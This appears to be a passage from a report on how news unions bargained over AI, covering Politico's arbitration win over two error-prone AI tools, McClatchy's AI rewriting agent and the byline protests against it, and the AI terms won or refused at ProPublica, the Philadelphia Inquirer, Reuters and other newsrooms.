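The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its energy and environment publication, E&E News. Its members ratified their first contract in 2024, after 20 months of negotiations. The three-year contract includes some of the industry's first AI terms, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*.

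The AI section of Politico's union contract requires the company to give the union 60 days' notice, and bargain in good faith, before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect members' job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must also have human oversight and meet Politico's own ethical standards, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The contract also provides higher severance pay when layoffs are related to AI, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*.

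Politico used the first disputed tool, Live Summaries, during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and that year's vice presidential debate. The tool's unedited, AI-generated accounts appeared near the top of the homepage. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*, one used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union said Politico then quietly removed the errors instead of following its usual corrections procedure.

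The second tool, Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's paid policy service. Subscribers could request a report of about 500 words on a policy question, with a headline and citations to articles by Politico's journalists. No editor reviewed the reports. *AI in Court* (Reiber, 2025) mentions a *Wired* report that Politico's AI had failed to recognize that the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision on abortion, in 2022.

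### How Politico defended them

The union filed its first grievances in August 2024 and presumably added the second tool later. The two sides argued the case before an arbitrator on 11 July 2025.

Politico mainly argued that the contract did not cover the tools. It could hardly claim that they were accurate. A questioner showed Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, some of Report-Builder's faulty output and asked whether he would publish it as articles. He answered that the information "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no", according to Nieman Lab's account of the hearing transcript, as quoted by Talking Biz News.

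Politico originally argued that its Live Summaries "were just transcripts" and so did not affect reporters' jobs, because reporters don't transcribe things. This is the account workers gave Reiber for a publication that supports unions, so Politico may have made the argument better. As reported, the argument is weak. A transcript may contain any phrase a speaker used, including "criminal migrants", but a summary presents the phrase as Politico's own. A summary can also credit the wrong politician with a decision, which a correct transcript can't do. And describing what happened at a convention is close to the center of a political reporter's job.

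Politico had a better argument about Report-Builder. Schatz testified that it was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial workers did not review its reports. He added, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article", MediaPost reported. News companies sell products that journalists don't edit, such as databases, and a contract with journalists needn't cover all of them.

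But Report-Builder wrote prose about policy under Politico's brand and cited its reporters by name. The argument is also partly circular. The complaint was that Politico had left editors out, and Politico cited their absence as a reason editorial standards did not apply. Engineers build most AI tools, so if that reason were enough, a company could avoid almost any human oversight rule by having its engineers launch the tool.

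### The award and what Politico gave up

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025, finding that Politico had launched both products without the notice, bargaining and human oversight that the contract required. Outsiders know his reasoning mainly from the union's summary and a few quotations, so it is unclear exactly how he answered each of the company's arguments. To find a breach of the notice term, he must have decided that the tools either affected journalists' duties enough to trigger it or could have led to layoffs. He must also have rejected the idea that the contract doesn't cover products built outside the newsroom.

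He also criticized the quality of the output, which included "erroneous and even absurd" material, according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. He wrote that AI was the "clear winner" if the goal was speed and accuracy could be sacrificed, but that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work when accuracy was the baseline.

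Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would keep their commitments under the contract. They also wrote, "we do not plan on being left behind", according to Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

The two sides then negotiated a remedy, and in May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, as the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union did not announce any payment to its members or any corrections for subscribers who had relied on the reports.

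The union won clearly but slowly. The ruling came 15 months after the first grievances, and the remedy about six months after that. By then, voters had long since read the convention summaries, and Report-Builder seems to have been available for more than a year. A publisher that cared only about the next few months could have decided that breaking the contract was worth it.

The union called the award an important precedent for the whole American news industry, but an award interprets one contract, and arbitrators elsewhere don't have to follow it. It may still influence other publishers through their lawyers, who can now tell them that a union has enforced such a clause and that the publisher in that case lost two products.

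### The clauses side by side

The Tech Guild's committee clause and Politico's AI section differ on almost everything that affects enforcement:

| | Tech Guild committee clause | Politico AI section |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A request from the Guild, twice a year | A new AI tool that materially affects duties or could lead to layoffs; any AI used in newsgathering |
| Who must act | Both sides, by meeting | Management, by giving notice, bargaining and ensuring human oversight |
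| What counts as a breach | Probably only a refusal to meet | Launching a tool without notice or bargaining; using AI without oversight or below ethical standards |
| Who decides | Presumably an arbitrator, who would have little to decide | An arbitrator |

The trigger for notice at Politico is open to argument, because "materially" is about as vague as "substantial" in the Times's principles. Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the PEN Guild, described the term slightly differently from her union's later summary. In a *Wired* interview quoted in *Politico, E&E News union gear up for AI fight* (Roush, 2025), she said it covered "any use of new technology" that materially affects job duties. If that is the contract's wording, the same term at the Times could cover DX without a debate about whether DX is AI.

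The notice term mostly protects employees from surprises, and even with bargaining it would have done little for Politico's readers. If the company had given the union 60 days' notice and bargained in good faith without reaching agreement, it might have been free to launch Report-Builder with its errors. The human oversight term also protects readers, because it would still have required someone to check the reports.

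The oversight term works partly because it is short. The union and Politico agreed that AI must meet Politico's existing standards, rather than writing a code of AI ethics into the contract. An arbitrator can check a summary against a stylebook, but could not make a similar check under Times management's offer to let its guidelines "inform" its use of AI.

This partly answers Lacey's objection that a contract can't keep up with the technology. Politico agreed to its AI terms before Report-Builder existed, and they still applied because they didn't depend on how a particular tool worked. Management could presumably keep revising its ethical standards during the contract, but it would have trouble lowering them for AI alone, because the union says AI-generated content has to meet the same standards as human reporting.

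Lacey could reply that Politico's experience is what he wants to avoid. The company lost a product it might have improved, and AI models have become much more accurate since 2024. A publisher whose summaries contained one error in 10,000 would still break the oversight term if nobody checked them. The arbitrator's remarks about AI and human work would also worry an editor who thinks editors should make such judgments. But in this case the arbitrator didn't have to second-guess the newsroom much, since its own deputy editor-in-chief had said he would not publish the material.

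Both unions will probably lose some of this protection in 2027, when their three-year contracts should expire. Under the *Litton* decision, an arbitrator would generally not hear a dispute over a tool that management launches after they expire, which is a serious loss for a clause whose value depends on arbitration.

### Whether either clause would have stopped the two errors

Neither clause would likely have stopped Preston's review from repeating Kent's words. Under the Tech Guild's clause, a committee could have discussed freelancers and AI at one of its 2025 meetings. Its members might have suggested that editors ask contributors whether they had used AI, and management could have accepted or ignored the suggestion.

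Politico's notice term would not have applied, because the Times did not introduce the tool that Preston used. The human oversight term looks more promising, since the published paragraph fell well below the paper's ethical standards. But the Times could say that Preston, not the paper, had used AI, and that its editors had read the review before publication. The Guild might answer that this oversight meant little because the editors didn't know that any of the text was AI-generated. An arbitrator who agreed could perhaps tell the Times to start asking contributors whether they used AI, but that would have come long after January.

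The invented Poilievre quotation fits the words of Politico's clause much better. Looking for a politician's recent remarks is newsgathering, the reporter used AI to do it, and nobody compared the answer with the video. The Times has not said whether it supplied the tool or the reporter chose it herself. If the Times supplied it, the notice term might have helped too, because the Guild could have used the 60 days to ask how the tool distinguished real quotations from summaries, and someone might have noticed that it didn't. If the reporter chose it, management would have had nothing to announce.

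Even so, the Guild might not have wanted to bring the case. The Times would have answered a grievance by saying that its rules were sound and a journalist had failed to follow them. To win, the Guild would have had to argue that the paper left her without proper oversight. If it lost, the ruling could help management discipline other reporters who trust a chatbot's output. The Tech Guild's clause would have avoided that risk, but only because its committee cannot issue rulings.

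At Politico, by contrast, no reporter was to blame, because the company itself decided to publish unchecked text. The Times's closest equivalent is its test of AI search summaries. If management argued that a search page isn't part of the newsroom, it would be repeating much of Schatz's defense of Report-Builder. Under Politico's terms, the Times Guild would have had a reasonable case against the test, although management could say that summarizing old articles isn't newsgathering. Under the Tech Guild's terms, the Times Guild could have asked to discuss the search page at the next committee meeting.

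## AI terms won and refused at other newsrooms

In early 2026 McClatchy, a chain of about 30 American newspapers, gave the same AI tool to newsrooms whose union contracts had rules on bylines and new technology, and to at least one newsroom with no union. This makes McClatchy the most direct test of what a contract changes.

### How McClatchy's tool works

Journalists give McClatchy's "content scaling agent" a link to one or more of the company's articles and choose up to five target audiences. The tool, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, writes new versions that are 200 to 1,500 words long. It also produces bulleted summaries, video scripts and explainers with phrases chosen for Google, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. In April the *Miami Herald* published a 212-word summary of its own nearly 1,100-word article about the scales supermarket customers use to weigh themselves.

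AI generates these versions, drawing on a reporter's work, and McClatchy says a person must review them before publication. Eric Nelson, a vice president for local news, told staff in March, "We need more stories and we need more inventory."

### Whose name goes on the story

In the spring of 2026, the credit on these stories varied from paper to paper:

| Newspaper | Union position | Credit on the AI version |
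|---|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times | No union yet | "Reporting by" the reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | Contract gives reporters control over bylines | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| Sacramento Bee | Contract lets reporters withhold bylines | "Edited by" an editor, "produced with AI assistance" |

At the March meeting, Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said of reporters with no contractual right to remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name". Reporters who had that right and used it would get no credit, she said, and the company would publish the AI version anyway.

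At the Bee, 31 of the union's 35 members invoked their right on 27 March. Five days later, the executive editor confirmed that he would respect it, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Managers at many of the chain's other unionized papers also honored such protests and used editors' names instead, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*. None of these cases required an arbitrator.

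The clause also gives reporters some bargaining power because, according to Nelson, McClatchy needed their names to show Google that the stories had "authority". But Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the *Idaho Statesman*, told CJR that his colleagues worried they would fall behind in page views, which their managers track, if they kept their names off AI versions.

Readers get much less from the clause. The Bee's article that mixed up Eric Swalwell's accusers was one of these AI versions, published in April after the union had won its point about bylines. When someone noticed the error, the paper removed the sentence without printing a correction, which CJR called an apparent violation of McClatchy's own policy. Greg Farmer, another McClatchy executive, said an editor had thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

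### Disclosure rules that McClatchy could change alone

All three credits in the table mention AI, including the one at the paper without a union. The contracts mainly affected whose name appeared. Company policy had more effect on whether readers learned about the AI, and McClatchy loosened its policy within weeks.

On 7 April, the company updated the tool so that it no longer put an AI notice on its Google explainers automatically, and journalists had to add one themselves. TheWrap found that McClatchy also took down the public AI guidelines on the Herald's website that month. In January, Clark had said of the Herald's AI policy that "they can change it anytime they like", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026).

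Vetter also told staff that a version might need no AI label if a reporter had "substantially" reworked it. She said reporters at the *Wichita Eagle* and Raleigh's *News & Observer* had chosen to use their ordinary bylines. In her view, an AI label played down the "blood, sweat and tears" that reporters put into the work. The Times Guild made a similar point in its letter when it complained that the *Times* had credited AI with its members' work, but Vetter used hers as a reason to tell readers less.

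This is the best example so far of what Aronow fears at the Times. McClatchy may have had an innocent reason for taking the guidelines down, such as a plan to rewrite them, but it did not answer TheWrap's questions. Its actions are weak evidence of what the Times would do, since the Times depends more on subscribers who pay because of its reputation. The case does show that a publisher can drop a guideline just as a new tool makes it relevant.

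### The grievances and the Northwest contract

Many NewsGuild contracts require employers to give notice, normally 30 days, before introducing new technology. The Bee's union learned of the tool on 20 March, when it heard that managers had already asked some members to work on it. Unions filed grievances in April at the Herald, the Bee, the Kansas City Star, the Idaho Statesman and four McClatchy papers in Washington State.

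Some of the contracts refer to a "major technological change", and McClatchy could argue that the tool isn't one, because the company had been publishing AI summaries since at least 2025. Nelson made that argument harder by telling staff that journalists who embraced the tool would "win" and those who were "defiant" would fall behind. Neither McClatchy nor the unions appear to have announced a ruling or settlement by early December. If the cases take as long as Politico's did, a ruling would come in the summer of 2027, when it might matter little that the company should have given a month's notice in March 2026.

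The unions in Washington and Idaho did better in their contract talks, which began in mid-2025. By January, McClatchy had agreed that generative AI would not interview sources or request public records. But it struck a sentence requiring human direction and review of any AI-created content, and proposed the word "substantially" to narrow it. It also refused to ban deepfakes or set a policy on correcting AI errors.

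Clark admitted that a deepfake clause was hard to write. A carelessly worded one might have stopped the papers from showing a simulated flood or a reconstructed crime scene, so the union focused on images and sound that a reasonable person might take for real. By early April the two sides had tentatively agreed on a clause that barred deepfakes and required human involvement when AI content relied "substantially" on a reporter's work. Clark told TheWrap that McClatchy had wanted "as much flexibility as possible", which is also what Times management wants.

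AI was still an issue when journalists at the five papers went on strike for a day on 26 May, according to OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026). About a month later they ratified a three-year contract, KNKX reported in *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). The contract bars McClatchy from using AI to replace staff, cut their pay or reduce their hours, and from having AI do union members' work without their direct control, according to Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026).

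The company also may not discipline members for a chatbot's mistakes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future*. That term addresses the Times Guild's complaint about the burden on writers more directly than anything the Guild is known to have proposed. It would also cause arguments. If the Times tried to discipline its Canada bureau chief under such a clause for the invented Poilievre quotation, her union could blame the chatbot, and management could reply that she had made a separate mistake by not watching the video.

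Journalists at the Centre Daily Times in State College, Pennsylvania, won the right to withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without a penalty. McClatchy had tested the tool there with a generic AI byline, then started using reporters' names in February. All seven journalists signed union cards that spring, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. They had their first contract in less than four months. Josh Moyer, one of the organizers, partly credited the unions that had fought for the same terms before them, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract*.

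### A ban on replacement, then layoffs

McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized workers on 10 September, about 40 percent of those the NewsGuild represents at the company, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 22 union members, including Clark, about ten weeks after the union won its ban on replacing staff with AI.

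The ban does not stop McClatchy from laying people off for other reasons, and the company has not said that AI was the reason for these layoffs. Mills Rodrigo reports that McClatchy told the Idaho union, in response to a formal information request, that inability to pay wages was not the reason. Clark said the union would go to arbitration quickly if McClatchy used AI to do the work of the people it laid off.

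It could be hard to prove that a paper has replaced a reporter it cut. In Tacoma, McClatchy cut the reporter who covered city hall and local schools. The union has a good case if the paper has AI write up council meetings, but a weaker one if the paper stops covering them, because then neither a person nor a program has replaced the reporter. The Bee's contract is weaker still, because it says only that introducing AI may not "directly" lead to layoffs. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter there, thinks that word gives the company a lot of leeway.

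### ProPublica's refusal to put guarantees in a contract

About 150 journalists and business staff at ProPublica, the nonprofit investigative newsroom, went on strike for 24 hours on 8 April 2026, the day after the Times Guild sent its letter. They had been negotiating a first contract since December 2023. AI was one issue, along with pay, layoffs by seniority and protection against unfair discipline, according to Poynter.

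The union wanted a ban on layoffs caused by AI. It also wanted members to be able to refuse a tool without punishment if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow them down or break ProPublica's ethical guidelines.

Management refused mainly because it considered the effects of AI unclear, and a spokesperson said ProPublica did not want to "make promises we can't responsibly keep". Tyson Evans, the executive who thought it was too soon for multi-year commitments, went further and told CJR that the contract was not "a useful vehicle to make any explicit guarantees".

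Uncertainty about AI is a better argument against the layoff ban than against the right to refuse a tool. ProPublica has never laid anyone off, so the ban would have no effect today, but its managers can't know whether that will still be true in three years. The right to refuse requires no prediction about the technology, because reporters would judge each tool as it arrived. Management might still dislike it, since a few reporters could hold up a program that everyone else relied on, and an arbitrator might have to decide whether they had acted in good faith.

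In March ProPublica published AI principles. It said it had first sent them to the union's bargaining committee, which "offered no meaningful edits". Mark Olalde, a reporter on the committee, said the union had no chance to bargain over them. Two days before the strike, the union filed an unfair labor practice charge. Olalde also complained that the principles ignored job protections and workers' input. That criticism is fair but may not help the union legally, because an employer has less to bargain over if its policy barely touches working conditions.

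ProPublica has promised the union that it will not use AI to make digital replicas of employees' work. At the end of April the two sides had no deal, and the union could call four more strike days under its members' authorization. Neither side appears to have announced a contract since.

### What the Philadelphia Inquirer agreed to

The *Philadelphia Inquirer* and its union reached a deal on 15 September, hours before an extended deadline. Members ratified it on 2 October by 156 votes out of 160. It runs until 2029, and its AI terms are unusually well documented, because the paper reported them itself. Perez-Castells (2026), in *Philadelphia Inquirer employees secure new union contract with raises and AI protections*, lists these:

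- The paper may not use realistic AI-generated images or video for editorial purposes.
- It may not use AI to mimic employees without their explicit consent.
- Employees may have their bylines removed from AI-generated content.
- Union employees must help create or verify any AI-generated content.
- Union members must take part in developing, training and maintaining AI tools.
- A joint committee will meet every month to discuss AI content, internal AI tools and changes to the company's AI policies.

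The list covers bylines, human oversight and likeness, three of the Times Guild's main demands. The committee resembles the one Times management has offered, except that it meets monthly and comes with enforceable rules. The Inquirer can evidently still update its AI policies, as Lacey wants to do at the Times, but an update can't override the contract.

The oversight term may have a gap, depending on its exact wording, because the union represents product engineers as well as journalists. If an engineer who builds a summarizing tool counts as helping to "create" its summaries, the Inquirer could publish them without a journalist reading them. Politico made a similar argument about its report generator. The union would presumably answer that somebody has to check each summary.

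Perez-Castells mentions no duty to tell readers about AI, no ban on AI layoffs and no share of licensing income. The reported terms protect members' names and their part in the work more than their jobs, which is a little surprising because Max Marin, the union's president, said many members saw AI as an "existential threat". The union may have wanted more and traded it for raises.

### Reuters and the Seattle Times

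Nearly 300 Reuters journalists and other staff had been working under an expired contract since December 2025. On 16 November 2026 almost 96 percent of them took part in a vote, and 94 percent of those voted to authorize a strike, according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). The union said management had rejected adequate human oversight of AI-generated content, reasonable compensation for people who lost their jobs to AI, and a share of AI licensing profits.

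Three weeks later, on 7 December, the two sides reached a tentative three-year deal with a 12 percent raise and "new guardrails on AI", according to *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract* (Lindsay, 2026). *Reuters union reaches tentative three-year deal* (Roush, 2026) reported that members were due to vote the next day. The initial reports do not describe the guardrails, which could include all three things management had rejected or just a committee. The full text will matter to the Times Guild's talks, because the Guild also wants human oversight and licensing money and the same local union negotiates for it.

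Management at the *Seattle Times* promised that AI would not write stories or interview people, but this did not satisfy the union. About 60 people picketed near the newsroom on 30 September, according to Seattle Gay News' *Seattle Times employees picket for AI protections and fair wages* (2026). *Seattle Times Journalists Picket Newsroom Over Low Pay* (Pauli, 2026) reported that this was the paper's first big labor action in decades and that, according to the union, the owners would not agree to a ban on replacing workers with AI. Kaste reported that copy editors and photographers are among those without protection.

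The Seattle offer does more for readers than for many employees. Subscribers would know that a person had interviewed the sources and written the article. But the paper could keep this promise and still replace a copy editor with a program that checks articles. Such a promise would not have helped the Times's art-production staff either.

### The terms by type

Journalists at three small papers in Skagit County, Washington, struck for three days in July and ratified a two-year contract in September. The owner can still change its AI rules whenever it likes, but it must notify the union and, if asked, negotiate over the effects (Fletcher, 2026, *Skagit News Workers settle for deal*). Cameron Martinez, a reporter there, called this a good compromise but not the "real solid ruling" he had hoped for. ABC News agreed to a three-year contract that bars layoffs of current employees due to generative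 AI and requires advance notice of new systems and meetings twice a year, the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

| Type of term | Agreed at | Refused at, at least at first | Sought by the Times Guild? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Several McClatchy papers, Politico, ABC News, Skagit papers | None reported | Not among its known demands |
| Disclosure to readers | None reported | The Times | Yes |
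| Byline | Sacramento Bee, Centre Daily Times, Inquirer | The Times | Yes |
| Human oversight | Politico, Inquirer, McClatchy's Northwest papers | The Times, Reuters | Yes |
| Job security | McClatchy's Northwest papers, ABC News; partly at the Bee | ProPublica, Seattle Times | No new clause; it relies on old terms |
| Likeness | Inquirer, McClatchy's Northwest papers, the Times (offered) | McClatchy | Yes |
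| Money | Politico (higher severance) | The Times, Reuters | Yes, a share of licensing income |

The row on disclosure is the most awkward for the Times Guild, because none of these contracts is known to require publishers to tell readers about AI, the demand closest to the Guild's letter. Unions may have pushed harder for terms that protect their members, or publishers may have resisted disclosure more because it affects what they print. Some contracts may also contain unreported disclosure terms. The Guild's proposals on bylines and oversight are much more ordinary, and management would have trouble calling them unreasonable when the Inquirer has just accepted both.

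### Whether AI moves too fast for a contract

Some union officials accept part of management's argument. Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents journalists at the Associated Press, told the Reuters Institute that AI was a "moving target" that changes again just when "you think you've got something done". He still wants to bargain over AI, and thinks the union and the AP need to keep talking as new uses appear.

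The contracts signed in 2026 mostly regulate things that change slowly, such as the use of a reporter's name and face. For questions that change faster, such as which tools to approve, the Inquirer has its monthly committee and the Skagit papers have a duty to negotiate over effects. A publisher can therefore make binding promises for three years without fixing its whole AI policy for that long.

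This weakens Lacey's objection to putting AI restrictions in a contract, but it gives little indication of how much publishers will lose by keeping their promises. The Inquirer's contract was two months old in early December, and the deal at Reuters was still tentative. No arbitrator is known to have interpreted any of the new terms. The publishers that signed may also be the ones that expected to lose least. A paper with no plans for AI-generated search summaries gives up little by agreeing that an employee will check them, whereas the Times was already testing such summaries in August.

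The Inquirer's ban on realistic AI images may be the first of these terms to cause a dispute. Suppose an Inquirer photographer removes a lamppost with the version of Photoshop that the Times has told its photographers to avoid, and the software fills the gap with an invented stretch of brick wall. An arbitrator might have to decide whether the result is a photograph or an AI-generated image, a question Times management could settle by itself.
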